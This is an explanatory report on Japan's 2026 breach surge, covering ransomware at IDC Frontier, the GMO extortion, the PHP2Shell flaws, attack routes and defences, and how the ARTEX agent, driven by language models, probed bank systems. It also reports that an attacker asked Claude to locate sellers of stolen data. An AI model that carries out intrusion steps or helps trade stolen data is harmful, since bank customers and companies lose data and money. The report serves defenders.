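A change to the anti-money-laundering rules, which the government had already decided on, will end the use of such pictures on 1 April 2027. The agency asked institutions not to wait until then. Customers will generally have to hold a card with a chip to a reader, such as a phone. A stolen photograph cannot pass this check because it does not contain the chip's data.

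The Japanese regulator cited leaks of customer data as the reason for its warning to banks, and Hayashi connects the warning with the breaches at Times Car and Nippon Rent-A-Car. Martins wrote that the regulator had warned banks "against accepting driving licences to open new accounts", following reports that AI had helped hackers break into nine banks. Both parts of this are wrong. The regulator's warning does not mention any hacked banks, and the Reuters story that Martins links to, dated 6 October, is about South Korea, where President Lee Jae Myung said that AI appeared to have played a part in attacks on banks.

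The regulator did not tell banks to refuse driving licences either. Banks will still be able to accept Japanese licences that contain a chip by reading it, according to News On Japan's *Mizuho Bank to Stop Using Driver's License Photos*. Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the agency had told banks to accept only identification with a chip. This is closer to the warning, but it makes an early move to the new system sound like an immediate ban on the old one.

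By 18 October, the banks Mizuho, Resona and Aozora had brought forward when they would stop using licence images, according to Mimura (2026), in *みずほ・りそな・あおぞら 銀行、運転免許証画像による本人確認の廃止を前倒しへ*.

On 12 November the Digital Agency proposed a similar change for people who link their bank accounts to My Number, the national identification number, or register an account to receive public payments through a bank. Residents of Japan could no longer prove their identity with smartphone pictures or mailed copies of documents, and bank branches would also have to read the chip, according to 日本時事新聞's *口座へのマイナンバー登録、本人確認書類の画像送信を廃止へ デジタル庁が案* (2026).

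## What stopped working, and how did one breach reach many firms?

Times Car kept operating after a breach in September 2026 exposed data on 6.6 million accounts. In October, a ransomware attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier left hundreds of organisations unable to use their servers, though investigators found no sign that the attackers had taken the data on them.

| Organisation | Data lost | Service lost |
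|---|---|---|
| Times Car | 6,628,007 records | None |
| JR East | Possible leak, not confirmed | Part of the service that emails its members |
| IDC Frontier | None found to have left | Servers in four zones, for at least 20 days |
| GMO Internet, which rents servers to currency traders | Logins for trading accounts | All the servers in one service, for more than three weeks |

IDC Frontier and GMO Internet both run systems for many clients, so each intrusion harmed people and firms whose own systems the attackers had not entered. Leaks spread similarly from providers that store other companies' data.

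### The attack on IDC Frontier

IDC Frontier rents out virtual servers through its IDCF Cloud service. A virtual server works like a separate computer but shares physical machines with others. A client can run its website or order system on one without owning any hardware, but when the provider's machines fail, the systems of every client on them stop at once.

The company described the attack in a series of notices. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *IDCFクラウドのランサム被害、495社のうち194社でバックアップ取り出し可能に 第6報で提供再開*, summarised the first six:

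- 7 October: at about 3:40 in the morning, part of the service failed in East Japan Region 1, a group of six zones. IDC Frontier cut the region off from the network and shut it down to prevent further damage. Later that day it said the cause was ransomware and that the attack had affected 495 companies and local governments.
- 8 October: the company traced the damage to four of the six zones. Virtual servers there had stopped and would not restart. It expected the data to be difficult to retrieve, and advised clients to rebuild their systems elsewhere from their own backups.
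- 9 October: it explained that SoftBank's corporate sales division was dealing with clients while IDC Frontier's engineers worked on the recovery.
- 14 October: it found that 194 of the 495 clients could get their data back from backups after all.
- 18 October: it reopened a backup service, mainly so that clients in the undamaged zones and regions could copy their data to another cloud or to their own machines.

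The figure of 495 therefore comes from IDC Frontier itself. It covers organisations with IDCF Cloud contracts, and not the customers those organisations serve.

The 194 clients had used a snapshot function, which saves a copy of a virtual server's storage at a given moment. IDC Frontier worked with outside specialists to confirm that these copies were safe. The notice of 14 October gave no outlook for the other 301 clients. Those without their own backup may have lost their data permanently, even though nobody stole it.

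The attackers reportedly claimed to have encrypted 225 databases holding 3.6 petabytes of data and deleted more than 550,000 snapshots (Alion [阿利恩], 2026, *日本軟銀旗下IDC Frontier雲端遭勒索軟體攻擊 495家企業與地方政府受波及*). Nobody has verified this, and any deletion was incomplete, since 194 clients still had usable snapshots.

The intruder viewed the registration details of 48 companies on the portal that clients use to manage their servers and check their bills. These details included login IDs, scrambled passwords, contact addresses and monthly charges. Two of the email addresses may have contained a person's name. IDC Frontier found no sign that any of these details had left its systems.

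The company published its conclusions on 27 October in *【第7報】不正アクセスに関する調査結果および今後の対応について* (2026), when servers in the four zones had been down for 20 days. It said no data had leaked and blamed a flaw in open-source software, according to INTERNET Watch's *「IDCFクラウド」が不正アクセスの調査結果公開、データ流出は「ありませんでした」* (2026). The company expected to reopen the service in stages.

The outage also created work for clients whose servers were undamaged. IDC Frontier switched off the management console in its other regions while it checked that they were safe. Until the console was back on, clients had to ask the company's staff to start or stop their servers.

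IDC Frontier ran the servers, but SoftBank had taken over the clients' contracts on 1 April in a reorganisation that IDC Frontier had explained to customers in a notice dated 12 March.

### What went down with IDC Frontier

By the evening of 7 October, several companies had announced that the outage had stopped or disrupted their services. Umebayashi (2026), in *IDCFクラウドへの不正アクセス、ランサムウェア攻撃と明らかに 運営会社が回答*, names Greenwich, which provides services to online shops, and Six Apart, which supplies the web publishing system Movable Type. Both have business clients, so the disruption could reach organisations that had no contract with IDC Frontier.

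Other websites had been unreachable since that morning, including those of Ibaraki Prefecture and its police, the city of Kodaira in Tokyo, the news agency Jiji Press, a zoo, and the football clubs Kyoto Sanga and Shimizu S-Pulse. JRA-VAN World, an information service on overseas horse racing, had stopped completely. Some of these organisations blamed a cloud provider or a server management company, but none had publicly named IDC Frontier when Umebayashi wrote. The timing makes a connection likely, and two days later Kommersant's *Кибератака на дата-центр парализовала логистику и сайты властей в Японии* (2026) listed the Ibaraki authorities among the affected clients.

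The attack also delayed physical goods. Nissui Logistics, a distribution company, temporarily halted shipments from all its sites, according to Alion.

On 9 October, JR Kyushu, another railway operator, issued a warning like JR East's, covering about 1.3 million accounts in the service it uses to send email. IDC Frontier later concluded that no data had leaked, so the attackers probably did not take either company's data. Finding no traces of a theft does not completely rule one out, because intruders sometimes delete the records of what they did.

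Macnica's count of 119 breaches includes none of this disruption, because Sejiyama excluded ransomware and the count closed on 6 October, the day before the attack. Martins describes the IDC Frontier case in the same article as the 119 and says the attack "reportedly linked data leaks to hundreds of businesses", but what those businesses lost was the use of their servers.

### Providers that store data for many clients

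Suppose the stationery chain pays an email delivery firm to send its monthly newsletter. The firm holds the chain's mailing list, along with lists for a hotel, a gym and hundreds of other clients. An intruder who reaches the system that stores these lists can copy all of them at once. The chain, the hotel and the gym then each have to work out which of their customers were on the lists, warn them, and possibly report the leak to the privacy regulator, even though nobody broke into their own systems.

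The breach at Arara, an email delivery firm, exposed 81 million addresses, about an eighth of the 666 million records that MM Research Institute counted for January to November. If the total includes each client's list separately, a person who subscribed to five clients' newsletters would be counted five times.

According to Jiji's *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan*, MM Research Institute attributed the year's increase to breaches like this, in which data from several client companies leaked together. The number of records leaked in October and November was 70 times that of a year earlier. An official at the institute advised companies to include their contractors in security audits, and contractors to hold as little client data as possible.

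Businesses use EPARK PeakManager to manage bookings, so it holds customer details from many shops. Li reports that 33 million records leaked from it. This figure is less certain than Arara's, because Li took it from the website daily.dev and gives neither a date nor the number of businesses affected.

A breach can also pass through more than one provider. In July KDDI disclosed the theft of addresses and passwords from the email system it runs for internet providers. Four days later KDDI Web Communications, which sells email accounts with its web hosting, told its own customers that some of their account details had leaked. The company explained in *CPI メールサービスにおける不正アクセスのご報告* (2026) that its email service ran on KDDI's system. Many of those customers are probably businesses that would then have to warn their employees.

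In *週刊CSIRTブリーフィング*, Mimura (2026) names two more providers, Commune and SpeeCAN RAIDEN, whose breaches had spread to their clients by mid-October. The attacks on GoQSystem and KARTE affected even more companies, about 1,700 and 2,200 respectively.

Macnica would count each of these attacks at most once, but the affected clients announce their leaks one after another over several days or weeks. To people following the news, one attack can therefore look like several separate attacks on unrelated companies.

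### The extortion of GMO Internet

The most aggressive attack of the autumn was on Onamae.com Desktop Cloud. The service rents Windows servers to people who trade foreign currencies with automated programs. These programs run around the clock, so traders rent a server to avoid leaving a computer on at home.

GMO Internet, Inc. runs the service. Its parent, GMO Internet Group, Inc., co-signed the public notices and is often named as the victim. Anderson and colleagues called the parent a "currency trading platform", but the breached service does not handle trades, and its customers trade through accounts at other firms. GMO Cybersecurity, which linked attacks on other Japanese companies to ARTEX, is a separate company in the same group.

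A trading program needs access to the customer's brokerage account to place orders by itself, so customers kept their logins on the rented servers. An intruder who got onto a server could take the login and trade with the customer's money.

#### From the intrusion to the ransom demand

The intruder had entered customers' servers by 5 August, according to the newspaper Toyama Shimbun, as cited in セカヤサAIブログ's *お名前.com デスクトップクラウド事案の概要と評価* (2026). If so, about eleven weeks passed before the company found out.

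FinWave Japan's *GMOインターネットグループ、「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」で不正アクセス 26,739件のサーバーに影響の可能性* (2026) reported that an enquiry on 19 October prompted GMO Internet to investigate. The next day the company found malicious programs on some customers' servers. It stopped accepting new customers, closed the control panel, and at 4 a.m. on 21 October began shutting down the servers on every plan. The intrusion may have affected up to 26,739 of them.

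Later that day the company received an email demanding about 8 billion yen ($50 million). Customers also began to report trades they had not made. The attackers were deliberately making trades that would lose money, according to *「お名前.com」不正アクセス、補償申請約30億円に GMOインターネットが決算説明会で謝罪* (Hayashi, 2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack* that the attackers threatened to keep placing orders through accounts at more than 70 securities and currency-trading firms in Japan and abroad. They did not need to hack any of those firms, because a broker's computers would treat any order placed with a valid login as the customer's. The attackers also threatened to publish data about GMO and its customers and to launch a ransomware attack.

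GMO asked brokers to block connections from its own service and to end all active sessions. Some trading programs can stay logged in after the customer changes the password, so a new password alone might not have shut the attackers out, according to CBINEWS's *日本云桌面服务遭入侵，GMO拒付5000万美元赎金并请求封禁自家入口* (2026). OANDA Japan, one of the brokers, briefly held back withdrawals while it ran a security check.

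#### The refusal and the deadline

GMO refused to pay, arguing that payment would not guarantee that the attackers would delete the data or stop misusing it. It went to the police on 22 October, and two days later it asked the government to use its new active cyber defence powers against the attackers.

The hackers then issued a public statement asking for $1 million, according to *GMO「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」へのサイバー攻撃でハッカーが犯行声明、100万ドル（約1億5,700万円）を要求 顧客PCへの情報窃取も主張* (Mimura, 2026). It is unclear why this was so much less than the sum in the email. The attackers may have lowered their demand, or the statement may have come from someone else.

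The statement also claimed that the hackers had stolen information from customers' own computers. Traders control their rented servers from a home or office PC over a remote desktop connection, which can give the server access to parts of the PC. Mimura examined six logs that had become public and concluded that the attackers might have collected information this way.

From 25 October, GMO asked customers to lend it their PCs, and employees travelled around the country to collect them. Its in-house security team examined the machines for malicious programs.

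The attackers then threatened to publish customers' information and launch a ransomware attack at noon on 27 October. Two hours before the deadline, GMO Internet Group's *【重要】「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」への不正アクセスに関する現在の対応について（第8報）* (2026) asked customers to scan their PCs for viruses and back up their files. It also asked them to disconnect their PCs from the network, shut them down and unplug the cables before noon.

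Anderson and colleagues reported that hackers claimed to have published a "trove" of sensitive customer information. GMO Internet, however, said that the attackers published one customer's information on 27 October and that it had found no further releases by 13 November. It had warned earlier that anything the attackers published might be partly false. The attackers may still have taken much more than they released, since the trades show that they had working logins for many accounts.

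#### What customers could not do

Customers lost their rented servers on 21 October, and the service was still closed on 13 November. Their automated trading stopped unless they could move it elsewhere. Anyone with an automated trade open at the time would have had to manage it by hand from another device.

GMO also told customers not to change their broker passwords from the service's servers. It told them to check their balances and trading histories for orders they did not recognise, and to close any sessions still open at their brokers. It offered them a free replacement service for six months.

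The group's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, admitted that its in-house hackers had already told the service's team what needed improving. The team had moved cautiously to avoid disrupting the service and had put other problems first. Toyama Shimbun reported that the in-house hackers gave a warning in April 2024, more than two years before the breach became known. By 2 November GMO had not said whether the intruder used a weakness they had reported.

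#### What the attack cost

GMO Internet promised to make good the losses from unauthorised trades and to pay every customer 5,000 yen (about $32), whether or not they had lost money. Hayashi reported the figures that it gave with its results on 13 November:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claims for trading losses on 2,943 accounts | About 2,998 million yen |
| Claims for the 5,000 yen payment, from 10,976 customers | About 55 million yen |
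| Special payment to the customer whose data the attackers published | Up to 3 million yen |
| Investigation | At least 60 million yen |
| Lost sales while the service is closed | About 300 million yen a quarter |
| Most that its cyber insurance can pay | 1,100 million yen |

The average claim for trading losses was about 1 million yen ($6,500). GMO Internet still had to check the claims, so it may pay out less. Customers had until 30 November to claim the 5,000 yen, so the total for those payments could rise to 133 million yen.

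The company put its direct costs at 3.05 billion yen, roughly the sum of the claims it had received so far and about 40% of its operating profit for the first nine months of the year. Insurance will cover at most about a third of these costs. GMO Internet left its annual forecast unchanged because it could not yet work out the full cost. Its president took a 25% pay cut for three months, and two other executives took cuts of 20%.

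The direct costs are less than half the ransom. But paying would not have reversed the trades the attackers had already made, so GMO would probably have had to compensate customers anyway.

### Other outages and losses

A leak can cost a company more than an outage. Park24's special loss of 5.5 billion yen over the Times Car leak was well above GMO Internet's direct costs, because Park24 had far more people to compensate.

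Fraud with stolen data is harder to measure, since victims may not know which leak their details came from. GMO is the clearest case because the unauthorised trades began within hours of the ransom demand and involved logins that customers had stored on the breached servers. Skyticket has confirmed one case of misuse. Opportunities for fraud grew, as breaches that exposed user IDs and passwords rose 36-fold in MM Research Institute's figures for the first 11 months of 2026, and those affecting credit card information rose 46-fold.

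Some companies took systems offline themselves to contain an intrusion. Ishikawa Computer Center, an IT services firm, discovered on 16 October that someone had broken into its customer support site. It suspended the site and cut off the server, according to *石川コンピュータ・センター、顧客向けサポートサイトに不正アクセスによるサイバー攻撃でサービス停止、5月のメールサーバー事案とは別* (Mimura, 2026). Two days later, it was still investigating how the intruder had got in and could not tell customers when the site would return.

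Ransomware also caused disruption throughout the year. Mimura's *2026年 ランサムウェアの事例* (2026) lists IDC Frontier, Osaka Metropolitan University, the Keio railway group, Saga University, Tottori Prefecture and the Washington Hotel chain among the victims. ITmedia's *システムが止まった その1週間、情シスは何をしていたのか？* reports that system shutdowns in 2026 also stopped frozen food deliveries and taxi dispatch, and that recovery took up to a week.

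## How did the attackers get in?

The public does not know how most of the breaches happened, because the victims did not explain. The evidence comes from the minority of announcements that gave a cause, logs that investigators examined after attacks, and files that attackers left on their own servers.

### Three routes into a web system

Sejiyama groups attacks on web systems by whether the intruder uses a flaw in shared software, a login, or a flaw specific to one site.

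Few companies write all of their website's software. The stationery chain would probably build its online shop with a ready-made package that thousands of other shops also use. If the package has a flaw, an attacker can use the same method against every shop that has not installed the patch. One such flaw, React2Shell, became public on 3 December 2025. It affected React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and let outsiders run their own code on a server without logging in. JPCERT/CC (2026) described a case in which several attackers exploited it within a short time, causing several incidents at once. Specialists can usually work out a defence fairly quickly, and the same defence then works for everyone.

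An intruder with a working login can get in without exploiting a software flaw. Suppose the person who runs the stationery chain's website chooses an easily guessed password. An attacker who guesses it can do anything that person can, including downloading the membership list and creating a second account to use after the password changes. Attackers also get passwords through phishing, or from malware that collects the ones saved on a computer.

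Other faults are specific to one site's code or settings, such as the missing check that exposed Ms Sato's profile. The chain's head office might also have a page with a button that exports the whole membership list. Unless the server checks who is asking, it will send the list to anyone who makes the right request. The developers may leave out that check because they assume customers can't use a function whose button they never see. Sejiyama suspects that some of the attackers found and used bulk functions meant for administrators.

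Until recently, attackers mostly relied on shared software and logins. To find a fault in the stationery chain's own code, they would have to learn what each function does, what data it returns and who should be able to use it. The next shop has different code, so they would have to start again. A list of a few thousand stationery customers would rarely have been worth that effort, but an AI agent that could do some of the work would make such an attack more worthwhile.

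### What the companies said

Sejiyama assigned each of the 81 breaches disclosed between 1 July and 6 October to one group, using the main explanation that the organisation gave:

| Stated cause | Breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared software, such as a product or plug-in | 9 | 11% |
| Stolen login details or an attack on passwords | 4 | 5% |
| Fault in the site's settings or access control | 3 | 4% |
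| Too little explanation to classify | 65 | 80% |

Flaws in shared software account for more than half of the 16 breaches with a stated cause, but the same may not be true of the other 65. A company may find it easier to blame another firm's product than a mistake in its own code. Investigators may also recognise a catalogued flaw more quickly than one nobody has seen before.

Misused logins may be under-represented too. *LAC SECURITY INSIGHT 第17号* (2026) attributes 15% of the security firm LAC's emergency call-outs from April to June 2026 to misused logins, and 29% to server break-ins of all kinds. Misused logins therefore caused about half of the server break-ins that LAC handled just before the surge, compared with a quarter of the explained breaches in Sejiyama's table. The two samples differ, however, since LAC's includes misuse of cloud services and Sejiyama's excludes attacks that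 tried reused passwords on customers' accounts.

Some organisations described what the intruder did without explaining how the intruder got in. The intruder installed or ran a malicious program in 11 cases, viewed or took data through an API or a database in nine, and created unauthorised accounts or keys in six. Two organisations reported deleted data, two reported emails sent from the breached system, and one reported a download through the site's normal export function. Some breaches are counted in more than one of these categories. The 11 malicious program cases suggest that a fair number of intruders did more than request data from a badly protected API.

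### What investigators found in the logs

Sejiyama also had information from firms that had responded to attacks and analysed the logs. Attackers' searches for faults unique to one site were prominent in these logs, although such faults are the least common stated cause. Attackers explored whole sites, using the pages and APIs as a normal user would while looking for any fault that would give them data. They also tried weak passwords on administrators' pages and exploited some known vulnerabilities. Sejiyama concludes that they were trying whatever might work on each system.

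The attackers sometimes tried to steal data while they were still exploring a site. Some attacks came from the same internet addresses, which fits Sejiyama's view that the attackers reused successful methods on other sites.

The logs would be consistent with the announcements if many of the 65 unexplained breaches began with a site fault. But Sejiyama does not say how many cases the logs cover, and an attacker may spend hours looking for faults in an API and still get in with the administrator's password.

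The government's later findings also point to ordinary weaknesses. On 5 November the National Cybersecurity Office blamed several leaks on poor security in app development, badly configured websites, and outdated or unsupported software, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起* (2026). It did not say how many breaches each weakness had caused.

The office had confirmed several kinds of intrusion:

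- Attackers got into administrators' pages that were open to the internet by guessing passwords or bypassing a faulty login check.
- Outsiders could reach functions that developers had meant only for testing or maintenance.
- Intruders broke into a contractor's systems and went on from there to its client's.

It also suspected that some attackers combined weaknesses that security testers had rated as fairly minor. For example, the stationery chain's site might reveal whether an email address belongs to a member and also allow unlimited login attempts. A tester could reasonably rate each weakness as minor, but together they would let an attacker identify members and then keep guessing their passwords.

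### JPCERT/CC's alert

JPCERT/CC issued its alert, *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026), on 8 October. It described its information as limited and fragmentary, and said that the methods it listed did not apply to every case. The alert covers three patterns of attack:

- Scanning for known vulnerabilities. Attackers seemed to check each target for many different flaws, rather than using one flaw against everybody. They may also have looked for configuration files and backups that the owner had left within reach.
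- Misuse of an app's API. Attackers changed users' permissions, created accounts and used internal functions that do not appear on the app's screens. Some used API keys stolen from a different system.
- A flaw in Metabase, a program that companies use to analyse their data. It allowed SQL injection. JPCERT/CC had already warned about this flaw on 14 August, and it linked several internet addresses to attacks between early August and early September.

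Metabase is a tool for a company's staff, and JPCERT/CC warned that other internal systems, including ones for managing employees, had also leaked data. The stationery chain might protect its online shop carefully but forget to protect a sales dashboard that uses the same customer database. If the dashboard is open to the internet, an intruder could reach the customer data through it without attacking the shop.

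#### Why phone apps help attackers

A phone app has to contain the address of the server it uses and the instructions for making requests, and some apps also contain a secret key. Anyone can download the app and take it apart to find them.

On 13 October the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, warned of "A2B attacks", which target the servers that apps use. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute found that attackers had collected Android apps from Google's Japanese app store, worked out which servers the apps used, and designed a separate attack for each server. The attacks exploit weak access control on the server, so the app itself may have no fault.

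JPCERT/CC found traces of this method on attack servers, the computers from which attackers run their tools. In *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), published on 15 October, it described servers that held copies of Android apps and programs for taking them apart. It also confirmed that attackers had used AI in scanning for known flaws and in attacking through APIs. The files are good evidence that attackers were using the technique, but they do not show how any particular Japanese company lost its data, and the apps on one server were for users outside Japan.

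### Did the attackers use zero-days?

Sejiyama reported that, as of 6 October, the attackers were using known vulnerabilities and more basic faults in permissions, settings and logins. Many organisations feared that attackers were using AI to discover zero-days, or unknown flaws, in widely used software, but nobody had confirmed such a case by that date. Even a company that installed every update could lose its data to a zero-day.

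The government's 5 November list of causes did not include zero-days either. The closest thing to one was a pair of serious flaws in PHP, which its developers announced two weeks after Sejiyama's post.

### The PHP emergency

About 70% of the world's web systems use the programming language PHP, according to an estimate in News On Japan's *PHP Security Flaw Forces Shutdowns Across Japan, Including Takaichi's Website*. When someone opens a page on a PHP site, the server runs PHP code to build the page, often with information from a database.

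The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The intruder could then read the site's data and take control of the server. PHP's developers rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity, although they judged that an attack would be difficult and require certain conditions, according to FORSMILE's *【緊急】PHP CVE-2026-109618・CVE-2026-109619* (2026). On the most exposed type of server, an attack could succeed before the website's own code started to run. The stationery chain's login page and access control are part of that code, so they would not have stopped such an attack.

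The developers gave a day's notice of the patch but withheld the technical details. Attackers can study a patch to find out what it repairs, so website owners had to be ready to install it quickly. In *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, advised organisations to prepare for immediate updates and to consider disconnecting websites they could not update at once.

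The patch came out at 11 p.m. Japanese time on 21 October. About an hour earlier, Prime Minister Takaichi had urged people on social media to install it. Many organisations took services offline that night or the next day, as reported in Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026) on 22 October:

- Mizuho Bank and Daiwa Securities carried out emergency maintenance. MUFG Bank suspended some services, including online applications for investment trust accounts.
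- The railway operator JR West said that its group had suspended about 60 websites.
- Zensho, a restaurant operator, suspended the apps for its Sukiya beef bowl and Hama-sushi chains.
- The finance and health ministries suspended parts of their websites, as did the city and prefecture of Osaka. Police in Saga Prefecture took their whole site down.
- Takaichi's own website was offline overnight.

SoftBank also took services offline, according to *Japan to set up AI hacker team as PHP flaws knock services offline* (Stan, 2026). But Japan's bankers' association had found no effect from the disruption on settlements between banks, according to *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务* (每经网, 2026).

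These shutdowns were precautions, and other countries took similar measures. *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that the Netherlands suspended DigiD, which its residents use to log in to public services, and that Finland shut down all of its government's public online services. An outage at a Japanese bank on 22 October was not in itself a sign that anyone had attacked the bank.

#### Did the flaws cause a breach in Japan?

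No Japanese breach had a confirmed link to the flaws in the first days after the patch. On 22 October the government's chief spokesman said it had received no reports of damage. One organisation blamed PHP for a breach but corrected this the next day, according to the blogger bizfix (2026), in *PHPの脆弱性「php2shell」、総理の呼びかけから50時間*. By late on 23 October, bizfix had found no public confirmation of a successful intrusion anywhere in the world. The security firm Hunt.io observed somebody trying to break into 123 servers. Only about 57 of them ran PHP, and none of the attempts succeeded.

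On 26 October CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The agency did not say who the victims were, how many there were or when the attacks took place, according to FORSMILE's follow-up of 27 October.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which had set up decoy systems to attract attackers and study their methods, recorded attempts to use the flaws as early as 17 October, four days before the patch. It did not know whether any of the attempts had succeeded. If any did, attackers used PHP2Shell as a zero-day. The entry in CISA's catalogue does not settle whether they did, because the exploitation it lists may have happened after the patch came out.

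Even so, the PHP flaws are unlikely to explain much of Japan's surge. The 830 breaches reported to the privacy regulator in the first half of October were all on record by 16 October, the day before the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws. Times Car had detected its intruder three weeks earlier.

AI helped find the PHP flaws, according to Xinhua. The discovery led to a patch, and nothing suggests that the attackers of 17 October had used AI to find the flaws themselves. But the episode shows that AI can help uncover serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, as organisations had feared.

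Patching continued for weeks. PHP's developers issued fixes for four recent versions of the language, but none for version 8.1 or earlier, so owners of older sites had to upgrade or consider shutting them down. On 2 November the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, warned that some devices for remote access to company networks also contain PHP, as 日本時事新聞's *PHPの深刻な欠陥「PHP2shell」 IPA、VPN機器など組み込み製品も更新を* (2026) reported. Owners of these devices needed an update from the manufacturer. The developers then scheduled another critical security release for 19 November, covering every supported version, according to 窓の杜's *「PHP」に再び“致命的”な脆弱性、日本時間19日夜にセキュリティリリースへ* (2026).

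### Which defences close each route?

The main defence against known vulnerabilities is to install patches promptly, which requires a company to know what software it runs. The stationery chain would need to list its sales dashboard and network equipment as well as its online shop. The National Cybersecurity Office advised companies to start with systems reachable from the internet and to prioritise flaws that attackers are known to be using. Patching cannot stop a zero-day, but a company can reduce the danger by taking internal tools off the public internet.

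Sejiyama recommends strong passwords on administrators' accounts and multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A thief with only the password then cannot get in. But LAC warns that API keys and the accounts programs use to log in to each other may not require the second proof. JPCERT/CC advises companies to give each key as few permissions as possible, set an expiry date, and cancel it quickly if it may have leaked. Companies should also close contractors' accounts when the work ends.

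Flaws unique to one site take more work to fix because the company has to find and repair them itself. The server should check every request, including requests for functions not shown on the screen, and send back only the data the user needs. Developers should keep secret keys out of apps and web pages, because an attacker may be able to recover a key even if the app's code is scrambled.

Many companies pay for security tests that could find these faults. But Sejiyama notes that the tests often leave out administrators' pages, because the public is not supposed to see them. Companies also tend to test a site before it opens, but later changes can introduce new faults. The government therefore recommends testing again after important changes and while the site is in use.

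JPCERT/CC also recommends limiting how many requests a user can make in a given time. Suppose the stationery chain has 200,000 members and allows each account to request 60 profiles an hour. A thief using one account would need more than four months to copy the whole list, which gives the chain a good chance of noticing. A thief with 100 accounts could finish in about a day and a half, so a limit helps most when someone also watches for unusual activity.

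Sejiyama suggests looking in the access logs for large numbers of API requests from one address, sudden increases in error messages, and use of administrator functions from unfamiliar places. A jump in successful requests can also be a warning, because when a server is missing a check, a thief's requests succeed just as normal ones do.

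## What links the attacks to the AI tool ARTEX?

In October 2026, investigators found ARTEX on servers that attackers had used against banks in South Korea and companies in Japan. The South Korean evidence is more detailed because it includes records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. In Japan, GMO Cybersecurity found ARTEX on one server used to target about 20 companies. Eight of the companies that GMO identified as targets in its wider investigation had recently disclosed leaks, but GMO has not published evidence that ARTEX caused any of those leaks.

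### What ARTEX does

ARTEX is open source and works with outside language models, according to Umebayashi (2026) in *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査*. Anyone can therefore download, run and change its code. Neither Umebayashi nor Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, names the developer.

According to Li, who cites the Japanese website touchai.jp, the developer released ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 26 July and withdrew it on 8 October after confirming that people had misused it. Both dates are second-hand, but they fit other reports. Coker called the tool "recently released" on 8 October, and the US security firm CrowdStrike had described its use against South Korean banks on 7 October. The withdrawal would not have affected copies already downloaded.

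If the July date is right, ARTEX probably did not start the surge in Japan. Reports to the privacy regulator were already rising in July, and one intrusion that a company later disclosed had begun in January. But the tool was available before the much larger rise in September and October.

In a tool like this, the language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. Suppose one were testing the stationery chain's membership app:

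1. It surveys the app and lists the functions it finds, such as logging in, viewing a profile and changing an address.
2. The model picks something to test. It might notice that each request for a profile includes a member number, and suggest checking whether the server accepts somebody else's.
3. The software sends the request and gives the server's response to the model.
4. The model reads the response and chooses what to do next. If the server refused, it might move on to the address function. If the server sent back Ms Sato's profile, it would record a flaw and consider what else the flaw might expose.

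The agent repeats the cycle, using what it has learned so far. A conventional scanner runs a fixed list of checks and would probably miss this flaw, which exists only in the chain's own code. A model can often work out from a function's name what the function does and who should be able to use it.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacks it investigated ran from late September to early October.

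CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address, according to Coker. The server there was running ARTEX and had a publicly accessible folder. The folder contained a document in Chinese with instructions for a language model on how to carry out penetration tests. The document included a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main server. Open folders on that server contained ARTEX configuration files, as well as session histories and memory files from Claude Code, the US company Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running programs.

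The session histories are unusually good evidence because they show what the user asked the AI to do. A bank's access logs show which requests arrived, but investigators have to infer whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chose them. Based on personal details in one session, CrowdStrike suggested that the attacker might be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

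#### Which AI models the attacker used

The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services. Its main language model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker probably bought access through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology news site BleepingComputer.

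In some Claude Code sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the US firm xAI. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so its presence on a server does not show that Anthropic's model, Claude, did the hacking. Bot Mutiny points out that BleepingComputer did not say which model ran the attacker's other sessions. Coker reports that the attacker did ask Claude to help find groups on the messaging app Telegram that sell South Korean data.

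#### What the attacks exposed

Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers use to check the progress of loans, and into another through a mobile system for employees.

*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that by 22 October, South Korean regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed information on about 100,000 people. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations its suspect attacked, so other hackers may have been responsible for some of the 16. Part of the evidence linking the suspect's records to the known breaches is that the records showed targets that news reports had already named as victims. BleepingComputer considered this enough to connect the two with high confidence.

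Moon describes the attacker as inexperienced. When asked what the AI had enabled this person to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team behind the findings, replied, "All of it." The tools found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injection, work that used to require specialist knowledge. Meyers also blamed poor security. For example, a bank that tested only its central banking system would have left its employee systems and APIs exposed.

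### Signs of AI in Japanese logs

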